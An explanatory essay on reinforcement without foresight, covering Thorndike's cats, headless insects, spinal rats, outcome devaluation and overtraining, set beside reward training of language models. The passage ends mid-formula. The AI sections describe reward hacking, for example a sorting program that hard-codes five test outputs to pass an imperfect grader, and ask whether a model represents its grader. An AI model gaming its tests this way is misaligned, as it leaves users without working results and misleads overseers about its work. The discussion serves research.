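# Reinforcement without foresight: conditioning in animals and reward training in AI models

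## What is learning by reinforcement, and what would foresight add?

Reinforcement makes a behaviour more likely because of what followed it. A rat that finds food after pressing a lever presses it more often. A language model, a program that writes text a piece at a time, gives more answers of a certain kind after a training procedure has scored such answers highly. Psychologists have studied reinforcement in animals since the 1890s, and computer scientists later used the same principle to train machines.

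A learner with foresight also represents a link between a present action and a later outcome, and uses that link to choose the action. A rat that presses a lever because it expects food and wants it has foresight in this sense, but a rat that presses only because past food rewards have made the sight of the lever trigger pressing does not. An observer may be unable to tell the two rats apart by watching them.

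### Cats in puzzle boxes

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike published his experiments on cats in June 1898 (Clark, 2019) and later made them a chapter of his book *Animal Intelligence*. He shut a hungry cat in a small barred box, usually about 20 inches long and 12 high, with food outside in plain view (Thorndike, 1911). The cat could open the door by some simple act, such as clawing down a loop of wire, turning a wooden button or pressing a lever. Thorndike timed the escape and then repeated the trial. If a cat had not got out after ten or fifteen minutes, he removed it and did not feed it.

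At first, most of the cats scrambled frantically, squeezing at gaps, biting the bars and clawing at anything loose. They paid little attention to the food and kept going until a paw happened to catch the loop. On its first trial in the box with a loop at the front, Cat 12 took 160 seconds to escape. Its next three escapes took 30, 90 and 60 seconds, and its twenty-fourth took 7. It averaged about 64 seconds over the first six trials and exactly 7 over the last six.

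Thorndike concluded that the pleasure of getting out had "stamped in" the impulse that happened to succeed, while the useless impulses died away. The cat did not have to understand the loop. His main argument was based on the shape of the learning curves. If a cat had understood the mechanism after seeing it work once, it should have escaped at once on every later trial, so its times should have dropped suddenly and stayed low. He found no such drop for any complicated act. For very simple acts one success was sometimes enough, but he accepted that a sudden drop there proved nothing about reasoning. He also described a box with a thumb latch, from which five of eight cats escaped but only three learned to do so reliably. The other two got out several times and then stopped trying, which would be odd if they had understood the latch.

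These are good grounds for denying that the cats had insight into the machinery, but much weaker grounds for denying that they expected anything. The curve would also be gradual if a cat slowly became surer that clawing the loop opens the door, or if it was sure early on and merely got better at the movement. Escape time measures how soon the cat performs the act, and several internal causes could make it do so sooner.

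One of Thorndike's boxes had no mechanism for the cat to work. He opened it for some cats whenever they licked themselves, and for others whenever they scratched. The cats quickly learned to lick or scratch as soon as he put them in. Over time the lick shrank to a turn of the head with a flick or two of the tongue, and Thorndike admitted he did not know why. So reinforcement needs no intelligible connection between act and result, and neither does expectation. A cat might expect release after licking because release has always followed licking, with no idea why, just as a person may expect a light to come on without knowing any electrical theory. Thorndike treated understanding how an act works and expecting that it will work as if an animal must have both or neither.

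### The law of effect, and some terms

Thorndike generalized the result into the law of effect. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, and so more likely to recur in it. Those closely followed by discomfort become less firmly connected and less likely to recur. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change. He also proposed a law of exercise, according to which repetition alone strengthens a response.

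He defined a satisfying state by the animal's behaviour rather than its feelings, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep. If he had defined it as whatever strengthens a response, his law that satisfying states strengthen responses would be true by definition. Timing also matters. He imagined four boxes in which turning a button opened the door after one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds, and predicted that a cat would learn fastest in the quickest box and almost certainly never learn in the slowest.

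Thorndike claimed that the two laws account for all learning, including in people. He denied that the idea of an act's result could by itself cause the act. On his theory, foresight would add nothing to the explanation of behaviour, and most of the later dispute is about whether he was right.

The outcome is the event that follows a behaviour, such as the open door, the fish or a shock. Punishment is the opposite of reinforcement, a change that makes a behaviour less likely because of what followed it. Both belong to instrumental conditioning, in which the outcome depends on what the learner does. In Pavlovian conditioning, a signal predicts an event whatever the learner does. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* includes the familiar example of a bell that regularly comes with food until the bell alone makes the animal salivate, even though salivating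 does not produce the food.

Contingency is how much more or less likely the outcome is when the behaviour occurs than when it does not. One can write it as a difference between two probabilities:

contingency = P(outcome | behaviour) − P(outcome | no behaviour)

Suppose that a rat receives a pellet in 60 per cent of the intervals in which it presses a lever and in 10 per cent of those in which it does not. The contingency, which is the difference between these rates, is 0.5. If the experimenter adds free pellets until the rate without pressing is also 60 per cent, the contingency falls to zero, although pellets follow pressing as often as before. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes experiments of this type, in which animals then press less. Closeness in time alone does not obviously predict this, though a defender of Thorndike can reply that the free pellets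 also strengthen whatever else the rat is doing.

### Two roles for a consequence

A consequence can help explain a behaviour in two ways. It can cause the learning, as when food follows a lever press and changes the rat. It can also be part of what the rat represents when it presses again. Food that the rat ate on Monday may explain why it presses the lever on Tuesday, even if the rat does not represent that food on Tuesday.

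The two roles can occur together, since past food can lead an animal to expect more, but they can also occur separately. Someone who hears that a vending machine is giving away free drinks may press the button for the first time because she expects a drink, even though no earlier drink from that machine has reinforced the press. Showing that a reward made a behaviour more common therefore doesn't show whether the learner has foresight.

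These possibilities correspond to two internal structures. In the simpler one, the situation triggers the response through a connection that reward has strengthened, but the connection holds no record of the reward. In the other, the learner links the action to its outcome and acts when it wants that outcome. Shea, Krug and Tobler (2008), in *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making*, describe these as two systems that many animals have. The habit system treats outcomes only as reinforcers, which strengthen links from sensation to movement. The goal-directed system distinguishes between kinds of outcome, such as relief from thirst and relief from hunger.

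Shea and colleagues explain that a habit system may store a value for each action, a running estimate of how much reward the action tends to bring in the long run. This value concerns the future in a limited sense, but it does not amount to foresight because it contains little about which reward will come or how. A learner that has only the value cannot tell that the value reflects a food it no longer wants.

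### When an action counts as goal-directed

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend a test they first proposed in 1990 for whether an animal's action should be explained by its goals. The action qualifies only if there is experimental evidence that it comes from a rational combination of a belief about what the action causes and a desire for that result. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, illustrate this kind of explanation with a rat that pulls a lever because it believes that food will come and, being hungry, wants food. If the rat lacked either the belief or the desire, it would have no reason to pull the lever.

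"Belief" here can include a representation without the structure of a sentence. Shea and colleagues give the example of a waiter who writes down "142" and a chef who then makes Sichuan beef with rice. The number represents the whole dish, but no part of it stands for beef or for rice. A rat's representation of what pressing a lever brings could be equally unstructured and still guide a choice.

Heyes and Dickinson argue that explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires requires special evidence because such explanations come too easily. It is easy to describe even a sunflower turning towards the sun in these terms. Unless someone can specify conditions under which such an explanation would fail, its apparent success does not support it.

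Heyes and Dickinson's best illustration is a pigeon that had come to peck at a small visual signal after it had reliably come before food. The experimenters then changed the rule so that any peck cancelled the food. The pecking died out because the signal no longer came with food. But once the bird had stopped pecking, food began to follow the signal again, and the pecking returned. The record Heyes and Dickinson print shows two full cycles in 40 trials, and they report that the pattern will often continue indefinitely.

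Their critics, Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, had suggested that animals in such experiments might mistakenly believe that approaching food works. In a similar experiment, chicks usually failed to get the food bowl by approaching it, but a success rate of around 30 per cent might be enough to sustain the belief. The pigeon's cycle is evidence against this explanation, because the food that revived its pecking came on trials when it had held back, and such trials don't support a belief that pecking brings food. The printed record covers one bird, but the argument depends more on the order of events than on the number of birds. The pigeon may still expect food when it sees the signal, but it lacks a working link from its own pecking to the food's arrival or loss, which foresight as defined above requires.

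Allen and Bekoff objected more generally that no single experiment can refute a claim about belief, because one can always adjust some other assumption. Heyes and Dickinson accept this and claim only practical value for their criteria. They give an example of how a test can mislead. An experimenter might make rats thirsty instead of hungry, see no change in an action that earns sugar solution, and wrongly conclude that the rats were not acting for the solution. The change of state does alter such actions, but only in rats that have already had a chance to consume the sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. A rat may have to learn what an outcome is worth to it in a new state.

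The criteria have become a working definition. *Hierarchical Action Control*, for instance, defines an action as goal-directed if it responds both to changes in its causal relation to its consequences and to changes in their value. *GOALIATH*, a paper on the theory of goals, suggests that requiring belief and desire may add needless theoretical overhead. But something like these requirements seems unavoidable for telling the two structures apart. Evolution and training both fit behaviour to the usual circumstances, so a well-fitted response will look sensible there whatever produces it. The structures lead to different behaviour only when the circumstances change, as when a peck starts to cancel food or an animal stops wanting what it worked for.

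### How reward trains a language model

The introduction to *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* describes the law of effect as one of the foundations of modern reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward. When developers apply it to a language model, the model has usually already learned to predict text from a very large collection of writing. The model receives a task, such as writing a program that sorts a list, and writes its answer in small pieces. For each piece, it computes the probabilities of the possible continuations, and the software uses these to draw one continuation.

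A grader then scores the finished answer. The grader may be a set of automatic tests, a comparison with a known solution, a person, or a second model trained to predict people's judgements. The score is the reward signal. A procedure outside the model uses it to adjust the model's parameters, the many stored values that determine its probabilities. This makes the choices in a well-scored answer slightly more probable and those in a poorly scored answer slightly less probable. The cycle repeats over many tasks.

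Training does not require the model to receive the score. Usually, the answer is complete before the score exists, and the score goes to the procedure that adjusts the model, not into the text the model reads. Some developers let a model see test results partway through a task and try again, but those results are text for it to work with, distinct from the number that changes its parameters. Unlike a cat, which tastes the fish it is rewarded with, a language model can be thoroughly altered by scores it never encountered.

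The model could still represent several consequences of its output, and three are easy to confuse. It might represent the effect on the task, for example that this program will sort the list. It might represent the score, for example that the tests will pass and the grader will mark the answer as correct. Or it might represent how the score will change the model itself, making it more likely to write such programs in future.

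When the grader is imperfect, an answer can score well without doing the task. Suppose the tests for a sorting program use only five lists. A program with the five correct outputs typed in passes every test but can't sort any other list. A model might write the same program either because it represents the tests and what will satisfy them, or because earlier answers of that form happened to score well, without representing a grader as it writes.

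Failing to foresee its own parameter changes would not distinguish a model from animals that act with foresight, because they don't foresee the changes to their brains either. A cat may or may not foresee the door opening or the fish beyond it, but nobody supposes that it foresees the changes to its synapses, the junctions between its nerve cells. Thorndike placed all learning at these junctions and called an animal's learning "an instinct of its neurones". Even a rat that presses a lever fully expecting food doesn't know what the food will do to its brain. A language model could in principle do better, since the text it learned from includes accounts of how people train such models.

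The fair comparison between animals and models therefore concerns the effect on the task and the score, though even there the match is imperfect. In the puzzle box, the door opened and a meal came with it, so a cat that expected one had good reason to expect the other. But a model can score highly without succeeding at its task, or succeed without scoring highly, so evidence that it represents one is not evidence that it represents the other.

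## Can an animal be conditioned without a brain, or without noticing?

Thorndike's cats may have expected the door to open when they clawed the loop, so their learning can't show that reinforcement works without foresight. Physiologists have tested whether it does by removing the brain or cutting its connection to the limb they train. If a consequence still changes behaviour after that, the tissue that learned had very little capacity to represent a later outcome. Psychologists have run similar tests on intact people by reinforcing movements too small to feel or linking rewards to pictures shown too briefly to see.

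### Headless insects

*Learning of leg position by the ventral nerve cord in headless insects* (Horridge, 1962) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Horridge hung up a headless cockroach or locust and gave one leg regular shocks whenever its foot was below a certain height. An insect has a chain of nerve clusters, called ganglia, along its underside, and these can still move the legs when the head is gone. Over about half an hour, the insect raised its leg for longer and longer periods and so received fewer shocks.

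Shocks might make an insect raise its leg regardless of when they came. Horridge therefore wired a second insect in series with the first, so that both received the same shocks. Later researchers call the first insect, whose leg controlled the shocks, the master and the second the yoked animal. The yoked insect's shocks had no fixed relation to the position of its own foot. After 40 to 45 minutes, Horridge separated the pair and shocked each insect only when its own foot fell. The former masters took fewer shocks than the former yoked insects, especially at the start. He got similar results when he trained one leg and tested another on a different segment of the body.

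The yoked control rules out explanations based on the shocks alone. Both animals receive shocks at the same moments, so injury, fatigue or general excitement from the shocks should affect them equally. A difference between them must depend on how the shocks were related to leg position, but the psychologist Russell Church pointed out in 1964 that it need not come from learning.

Suppose two machines that cannot learn have legs that jerk up at every shock and then sink at a variable speed. If the master's leg sinks first, the shock lifts both legs. If the yoked leg sinks first, no shock comes, and it stays down until the master's leg sinks too. The yoked machine therefore spends more time with its leg down, although nothing in either machine has changed.

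Horridge's retest avoids this objection, because each insect then controlled its own shocks. Willner (1978), in *What does the headless cockroach remember?*, found other problems with such retests. Yoked cockroaches later did worse than cockroaches that had never been shocked, so the former masters may look good only by comparison. Masters that Willner retrained within half an hour took fewer shocks than they had at first, but their legs were still raised from the first training, which made the task easier. Once he allowed for the starting height of the leg, the time since training made no significant difference.

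Willner argued that propping the leg up in any other way would have given the same score. This is memory only in the sense that a piece of metal keeps a trace of past treatment. Psychologists usually mean a disposition to respond differently to the same situation, and Willner found some sign of that immediately after training but little after 15 minutes. Cockroaches that he switched straight from lowering the leg to lifting it took an average of 128 shocks, against 68 for those that had a 15-minute break first. Eisenstein and Cohen reported in 1965 that an isolated ganglion kept the effects of training for 15 minutes, but Willner noted that they had found very similar effects in preparations from which they had removed the ganglion.

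### Rats with a cut spinal cord

Work on rats deals with most of these problems. Grau, Huie and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation*, review experiments in which they cut the spinal cord in the upper back. Signals from the hind legs then cannot reach the brain, so the rat feels no pain in those legs. Ferguson, Huie and colleagues (2012), in *Central nociceptive sensitization vs. spinal cord training*, checked that the cut was complete by confirming, among other things, that the rats did not cry out when shocked on the leg.

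The rat lies in a tube with its hind legs hanging free. Whenever one leg extends, a thin electrode on the paw touches salt water and closes a circuit that shocks a muscle in that leg. The shock makes the leg flex, which lifts the electrode out of the water and ends the shock. A yoked rat receives the same shocks regardless of where its own leg is.

Grau and colleagues do not rely on how long the leg spends in the water, which is the measure that Church's machines would distort. They calculate how long the average flexion lasts in each minute:

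mean flexion duration = (60 − seconds in the water) / (number of flexions + 1)

The average length of a flexion is calculated here as the time the leg spends out of the water divided by one more than the number of flexions. If the leg spends 20 seconds of a minute in the water and flexes 39 times early in training, the average is 40/40, or 1 second. If it later spends 6 seconds of a minute in the water and flexes 8 times, the average is 54/9, or 6 seconds. A master machine of the kind Church described would flex more often than its yoked partner, so its flexions should, if anything, be shorter. But the master rats' flexions grew steadily longer over 30 minutes, while the yoked rats' did not.

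With a weak shock, the rats soon stopped responding. The masters given a very strong shock behaved just as Church's machines would, so he was right about some conditions. The evidence for learning comes from shocks of intermediate strength.

*Metaplasticity and behavior* (Grau, Huie and colleagues, 2014) describes a retest that also meets Willner's criticisms. It included former masters, former yoked rats and rats that had received no shocks, and each rat's own leg now controlled its shocks. The experimenters first adjusted the shock so that every leg flexed with the same force, and set the electrodes at the same depth. The groups started out equal, but the former masters then learned faster than the rats new to the task, so they had kept something from their training besides a raised leg.

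The former yoked rats failed to learn at all. They flexed more often than any other group, so they experienced the contingency repeatedly, but their behaviour did not change. Six minutes of irregular, uncontrollable shock (about 180 shocks) can block learning for up to 48 hours. A tired leg muscle can't explain the deficit, because it also appears in the opposite leg and shocks to the tail produce it just as well. The deficit did not develop when the experimenters temporarily silenced the spinal cord with a local anaesthetic before the uncontrollable shocks. The masters had received just as many shocks and became better at learning, so the cord must be sensitive to some relation between the shocks and the leg.

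### The nerve cells involved

In more recent experiments on mice, Lavaud, Bichara and colleagues found that the spinal cord could not make this kind of adjustment without certain inhibitory cells in its dorsal part (the side towards the back), where sensory nerves enter (*Two inhibitory neuronal classes govern acquisition and recall of spinal sensorimotor adaptation*, 2024).

The procedure resembled the rat experiments. Masters learned to hold the leg up within ten minutes and their yoked partners did not, according to *Brainless memory makes the spinal cord smarter than previously thought*, an account from RIKEN, the Japanese research institute where the senior author works. A day later the researchers swapped the roles. The former masters kept their legs up, although the position of their own legs no longer affected the shocks.

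That alone might be another case of Willner's raised leg. But when other trained mice were tested under the original conditions on the second day, their legs reached the safe position faster than on the first. If their legs had simply stayed up overnight, they would not have had to reach that position again.

The researchers also disabled different groups of cells. Without the dorsal cells, identified by the gene Ptf1a, the legs did not adapt. Silencing the same cells a day after training left the learned position intact. Silencing a group near the front of the cord, which use the gene En1, made the cord behave as if it had never learned, and exciting that group sped up recall by 80 per cent. Learning the response therefore requires different cells from producing it later. Bichara (2024), in *Two distinct inhibitory neuronal classes govern acquisition and recall*, adds that the Ptf1a cells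 became persistently more active during learning and changed how signals from pain fibres were handled.

The experiments show that the spinal cord associates stimulation with leg position. RIKEN describes this as associating "an unpleasant feeling" with the position, but nothing in the experiments shows that there was a feeling.

### What the cord detects

Each shock begins as the master's leg extends and ends after the leg flexes, and either event might cause the learning. To find out which, Grau and colleagues delayed either the start or the end of the shock by a tenth of a second in their rats. The rats learned as usual when the shock ended late, but did not learn when it began late, so the cord is evidently not learning that flexing brings relief. Grau and colleagues call the onset of the shock the effective reinforcer, though in behavioural terms it punishes extension, which leads to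 longer flexions.

They suggest a mechanism similar to Pavlovian conditioning. A master rat's leg is always at about the same angle when the shock begins. Nerves in the leg carry signals about this angle to the spinal cord, and after enough pairings the angle alone starts to trigger flexion. This slows the leg's fall towards the position that triggers the shock. A yoked rat's leg is at a different angle each time, so no angle comes to trigger flexion. A late shock onset may disrupt learning in much the same way, because the leg has had time to move.

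Other work shows that a spinal cord severed from the brain can be conditioned. *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* (Grau, Hudson and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which a weak stimulus to one leg nerve came just before a strong stimulus to another. The weak stimulus came to produce a stronger flexion than it did in animals that had received the two stimuli separately. Reversing the order prevented the learning, and once the animals had learned the response, giving the weak stimulus alone made it fade.

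If this account is right, it shouldn't matter what moves the leg. In the usual experiment gravity pulls it down, but Grau and colleagues expect the same result if an experimenter or a machine lowered it, even if the animal did nothing. They would still call the learning instrumental because they define instrumental conditioning by the procedure, which makes the shock depend on the leg's position, rather than by the mechanism.

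They conclude that the cord is sensitive to the relation between response and outcome. The evidence supports this if "sensitive" means only that changing the relation changes what the cord later does. A master rat is much more likely to be shocked when its leg is extended than when it is flexed, while a yoked rat's leg position makes little difference to its chance of a shock. The shocks are otherwise the same, and the two cords end up behaving differently.

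But a mechanism can be sensitive to a contingency without representing it. In Grau and colleagues' own model, the contingency is a property of the apparatus. It ensures that shocks arrive at a constant leg angle, and this regularity links that angle to flexing the leg. The spinal cord has to keep some trace of the leg's angle at the last shock, but it doesn't have to represent what will happen if the leg extends or compare that with what will happen if the leg stays up.

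Grau and colleagues go further and propose that the spinal cord may directly perceive whether a stimulus is controllable, much as we can perceive a surface's distance from its texture without further calculation. Their mechanism requires only that the cord respond differently to regular and irregular pairings, and "perceive" suggests more than that.

The experiments don't exclude a form of spinal foresight in which the angle triggers some representation of the coming shock, which then causes the flexion. Even then, the cord would lack a link from its own action to the event, as did the pigeon whose pecks cancelled its food.

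### Retuned reflexes and arbitrary responses

A more basic objection is that the spinal cord has only adjusted a reflex. The shock makes the leg flex before any training, and training makes the flexion last longer. Grau and colleagues accept most of this. They can't use the same kind of shock to train either flexion or extension, and they can't train flexion with a wide range of outcomes. The psychologist B. F. Skinner used the word "operant" for behaviour that an animal emits, as opposed to behaviour that a stimulus elicits, and Grau and colleagues agree that spinal learning is not operant in this sense.

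Willner's headless cockroaches look more flexible. He trained some to keep the foot in the water by shocking them whenever it came out, and they learned this as well as the opposite. Learning either to raise or to lower a leg seems to involve more than strengthening one reflex. Longer shocks worked better for training them to keep the foot in the water, but they also pushed the leg down by reflex. Shorter shocks usually raised the leg, but cockroaches that received them still kept the foot in the water for longer than their yoked partners did.

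That is the best evidence against the objection, but Church's argument applies to it. The yoked cockroaches sometimes received shocks while the foot was already in the water, and those shocks would tend to lift it out, so the groups could differ even if neither had learned. Willner thought it safer to keep an open mind about whether the headless cockroach learns at all.

The objection does show a limit on what these preparations can learn, but consequences still play a part, since the rats' flexions lengthened only when the shock depended on leg position. It is also unfair to require a response that the animal has never made before, since Thorndike's cats could already claw at things. Their learning was arbitrary because neither food nor an open door makes a cat claw at a wire loop, so the link between clawing and its outcome had to come from experience. In the spinal rats, by contrast, the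 shock itself produces the movement that training prolongs.

Jonathan Wolpaw and his colleagues trained a spinal stretch reflex in monkeys using a reward that had no built-in connection with it. They gave the monkeys fruit juice for changing the reflex's strength. Grau and colleagues explain that the brain did the learning. But when Wolpaw cut the spinal cord above the reflex after long training, the change remained. The cord below the cut had no access to the taste of juice or to the monkey's thirst, so a past reward explains the behavior of tissue that can't represent that reward.

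### A sea slug and a single nerve cell

The sea slug *Aplysia* makes biting movements of its own accord, even when there is no food. In *Operant Reward Learning in Aplysia* (2002), Björn Brembs and colleagues tested whether this biting could be conditioned. They implanted an electrode on a nerve that normally carries signals when the animal eats, and stimulated the nerve each time the slug bit. Yoked slugs received the same stimulation regardless of when they bit. After training, the slugs whose bites had triggered the stimulation bit more often than the yoked slugs, and they still did so a day later.

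The researchers then found that a nerve cell called B51, which is active during feeding movements, had become easier to set off in the slugs that had learned. To test whether the cell could change by itself, they took B51 from untrained slugs and kept it alone in a dish. They made it fire with a pulse of electric current, then immediately gave it a small dose of dopamine, a chemical that carries reward signals in the slug's feeding system. The isolated cell also became easier to set off, but not when the dopamine came at other times.

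For the cell in the dish, the "behaviour" is a burst of electrical activity and the outcome is a dose of dopamine. The cell has no sense organs or neighbouring cells, and nobody has a good reason to think it represents the outcome before it fires. Yet dopamine given after a burst made later bursts more likely.

This may not be conditioning in the full sense, because the law of effect concerns responses to a particular situation, and the isolated cell became more excitable in general. But the experiment shows more clearly than any on a whole animal that a consequence can cause a change without a learner that foresees it. It also avoids the reflex objection in one respect, because dopamine given at other times did not produce the same change.

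### People who do not notice

People can say what they noticed, so researchers can ask whether someone with an intact brain can also learn from consequences without noticing. Ralph Hefferline and his colleagues reported the classic attempt in 1959, in *Escape and Avoidance Conditioning in Human Subjects without Their Observation of the Response*. They attached electrodes to people who were listening to music and occasionally added an unpleasant noise. A twitch of the left thumb, too small to see or feel, switched the noise off or postponed it. An amplifier detected the twitch from the muscle's electrical activity.

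The thumb twitches became more frequent when they controlled the noise. People who believed that the study concerned the effect of noise on bodily tension were astonished to learn that they had been controlling it. Others knew that some response would stop the noise and had tried to find it. One of them thought he had found it, a routine involving his hands, ankles, jaw and breathing, but he was wrong, and his explanation did not include the thumb twitch.

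These people heard the noise and presumably wanted it to stop, but they didn't realize that the twitch would stop it. Foresight requires making that connection. The pairing was also arbitrary in a way that the rats' was not, since the end of a noise does not normally make a thumb twitch. However, the experiment was small and compared people mainly with their own earlier twitching. A yoked group would have better guarded against the possibility that the changing noise altered muscle tension.

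Later researchers hid the cue instead of the movement. In *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (2008), Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues briefly showed people an abstract symbol, masked by images before and after it. People then chose whether to press a button. Pressing won a pound after one symbol, lost a pound after another and had no effect after a third. Not pressing never lost them money. People could see whether they had won or lost, and they gradually began to press more often after the winning symbol than after the losing one, although a separate test suggested they could not tell the symbols apart.

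The conclusion depends on that separate test, because with only three symbols, a person who occasionally glimpses one can learn its meaning in the ordinary way. Lina Skora and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning* (2023). Using the original methods, they again found apparent unconscious learning, but they could not establish with an additional check that everyone had been unaware of the symbols. When they adjusted the display to each person's threshold, asked about awareness on every trial and excluded the trials on which people had seen something, they found evidence that no learning had taken place. Their earlier paper, *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans* (2021), had reached the same conclusion.

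These failures are more convincing than the original success, because the improved methods removed the effect. But they may result more from the masking than from an inability to learn without awareness. In a further study in 2024, Skora, Scott and Jocham let people learn the rewards with the symbols in plain view, then masked the same symbols. People failed to use what they had learned. If masked symbols can't guide choices even when people already know what they mean, they are a poor test of whether people can learn without awareness.

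The failures also do not count against Hefferline's experiment, because the two experiments remove awareness of different things. Hefferline's subjects were unaware of their own response but fully aware of the noise. In Pessiglione's task, people knew that they were pressing a button and that pressing could win money, but not which symbol made a win likely. Even successful learning there would have involved foresight, because they would have expected that a press might win money.

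The dispute affects an argument about whether fish feel pain. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, Mason and Lavery (2022) reject simple instrumental learning as evidence of pain because spinal cords without brains can do it, and because people can do it without awareness. Skora and colleagues' results weaken the second reason where it depends on hidden cues. The first reason still holds if, as Mason and Lavery assume, an animal with a brain needs it to feel anything.

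## How can a test tell a habit from an action taken for its outcome?

Watching a rat earn food by pressing a lever does not reveal whether it expects the food. Psychologists therefore change something that only a rat with foresight could take into account and see whether its pressing changes.

### Making the food unwanted

Outcome devaluation makes an outcome unwanted after training, then tests whether the animal performs the trained behaviour less, even though the behaviour has not produced that outcome since. Adams and Dickinson (1981) used this test on hungry rats in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. The rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food and received another kind regardless of what they did. *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) reports that the foods were sugar pellets and grain pellets, and that some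 rats earned the sugar and others the grain.

Adams and Dickinson then took the lever away and made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, until the rats refused to eat it. For the experimental group this was the food they had earned, and for the control group it was the free food. Finally, the experimenters put the lever back but delivered no food. The rats that had come to dislike the earned food pressed less than those that had come to dislike the free food.

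With the lever out of the way, the rats could not associate the illness with the lever or with pressing it. The control group accounts for other possible effects of illness, such as making a rat sluggish or putting it off the box in which it used to eat the food. Both groups had been ill, and both now disliked a food they had eaten in that box, but pressing had produced that food for only one group. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated strictly within each session, with the same result. Later tests, in which the rats could earn food again, confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

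The free food is an especially important control because Pavlovian responses also tend to weaken when the food they anticipate is devalued. If the box excites a rat by signalling food, devaluing the food could make the rat less active, and it would press less even if it had no idea what pressing does. Dickinson and Pérez state in *Actions and Habits* (2018) that devaluation tests whether the animal's desire for the outcome matters, but that the result is evidence of a belief about the action only if it depends on the relation between the action and the outcome.

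### Why the test runs without food

Suppose a rat presses a lever purely from habit. Making the food disgusting while the lever is absent doesn't change the link from lever to press, so the rat should press as much as before.

If pressing the lever still produced pellets during the test, a rat pressing out of habit would taste something disgusting and soon press less, because ordinary punishment would weaken the habit. After a few minutes it would behave just like a rat that had stopped because it foresaw the bad pellet. When the lever produces nothing, the rat can't learn this way. It has never experienced a press followed by a disgusting pellet, so it can press less only by combining two things it learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad. Researchers use the same logic with language models when they change what a model believes about its grader and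 test the model before any further reward can train it.

Pressing without pay declines in any case, which is why experimenters compare groups and don't simply look for a fall.

In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) show that the result can depend heavily on whether the outcome is present during the test. Thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. Some rats became ill straight after drinking it, and others six hours later. In a test without sugar water, both groups performed the first action equally often. When the sugar water returned, the rats that had become ill straight away started at a similar rate to the others but quickly cut back on both actions. An experimenter who ran only the second test would have concluded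 that the drink's current value had controlled the first action all along.

Devaluation rarely stops pressing entirely, and it did not do so in the original work. The lecture *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes* quotes Dickinson's later comment that some residual pressing seemed unaffected by devaluation, and that he and his colleagues suspected it was habitual. On this view, habit and goal-directed action can both contribute to a rat's pressing at the same time, and devaluation removes only the goal-directed part. The rat could also keep pressing because it dislikes the pellet only moderately, or to find out whether anything has changed.

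### Overtraining

Christopher Adams reported in 1982 that the result depends on the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 did not, even though they would have refused the food. In *Investigating habits*, Smith and Graybiel (2014) call this kind of persistence a defining mark of habit. Computational accounts often explain it by model-free learning, which stores values from experience without predicting which outcome will follow.

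In the usual interpretation, foresight governs the action at first, but each reward also strengthens a direct link from the situation to the response, and this link eventually takes over. On this view, Thorndike's law of effect explains less than he intended. It explains how habits form, but not why a moderately trained rat stops pressing for a food that has become disgusting.

Repetition alone does not reliably turn an action into a habit. The title of a paper by Rescorla and Colwill (1985) gives a counterexample: *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. Perez and Dickinson also describe an experiment in which habit formation depended on the number of available actions. Some rats had two levers, one for grain pellets and one for a sugar solution. Others had one lever and received the second food at the same rate without pressing. After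 matched training, devaluing a food reduced presses of its lever in the rats trained with two levers, even when the test offered only one. Devaluation had no effect on the rats trained with one lever.

*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats in Bouton's laboratory that remained goal-directed for even longer. Pressing a lever earned them food only while a 30-second tone was on. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, they still pressed less once the food had been devalued. When the lever works throughout the session, as is more common, about 360 rewarded presses can produce a habit.

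Bouton and his colleagues noticed that their rats went unrewarded in about half of the tones, because the food was not always due before the tone ended. They therefore compared rats that could earn food in every tone with rats that could earn it in only half, while keeping the number of rewarded presses equal. Only the first group became insensitive to devaluation. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once its reward becomes predictable, and that an unattended action becomes a habit. His explanation fits the tone experiments well, but when the signal was the insertion of the lever into the box, the rats formed habits whether food was certain or not.

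Overtraining can have a similar effect in insects. In *Development of behavioural automaticity by extended Pavlovian training in an insect* (2019), Makoto Mizunami and colleagues reported that crickets briefly trained to associate an odour with water stopped responding to the odour once they had drunk their fill, while crickets given extended training still responded when full. So a response can stop depending on the current value of an outcome even in an animal whose brain is very unlike a mammal's. But the training was Pavlovian, meaning that the water came whatever the cricket did. The briefly trained crickets therefore showed only that their response to the odour depended on wanting water, not that they knew what their own actions would bring.

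### Paying for presses and paying for time

Adams and Dickinson succeeded where several earlier attempts had failed, and Perez and Dickinson attribute the difference to how the rats earned food. The unsuccessful experiments had all used interval schedules, in which a pellet becomes available after some time has passed and the next press collects it. Collecting nectar is a natural example, because a flower that an animal has just emptied needs time to refill. Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule, in which food depends on the number of presses. Each press might have a one in ten chance of producing a pellet, however long ago the last pellet came.

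A follow-up in 1983 compared ratio and interval schedules directly. Each rat on an interval schedule was paired with a rat on a ratio schedule, whose chance of food per press was set to match. Devaluation reduced pressing in the ratio group but not in the interval group. The experimenters then matched the number of pellets per minute instead and got the same result, so neither the chance of food per press nor the rate of food explains the difference.

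Interval schedules reward waiting, because the longer a rat pauses, the more likely a pellet is to be ready at its next press. That alone doesn't explain the insensitivity, since the rats with one lever and those with two had all worked on interval schedules, and only those with one lever were insensitive.

The standard explanation concerns how the rate of pressing affects the rate of reward. Perez and Dickinson write the relation for a ratio schedule as

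Y = nB

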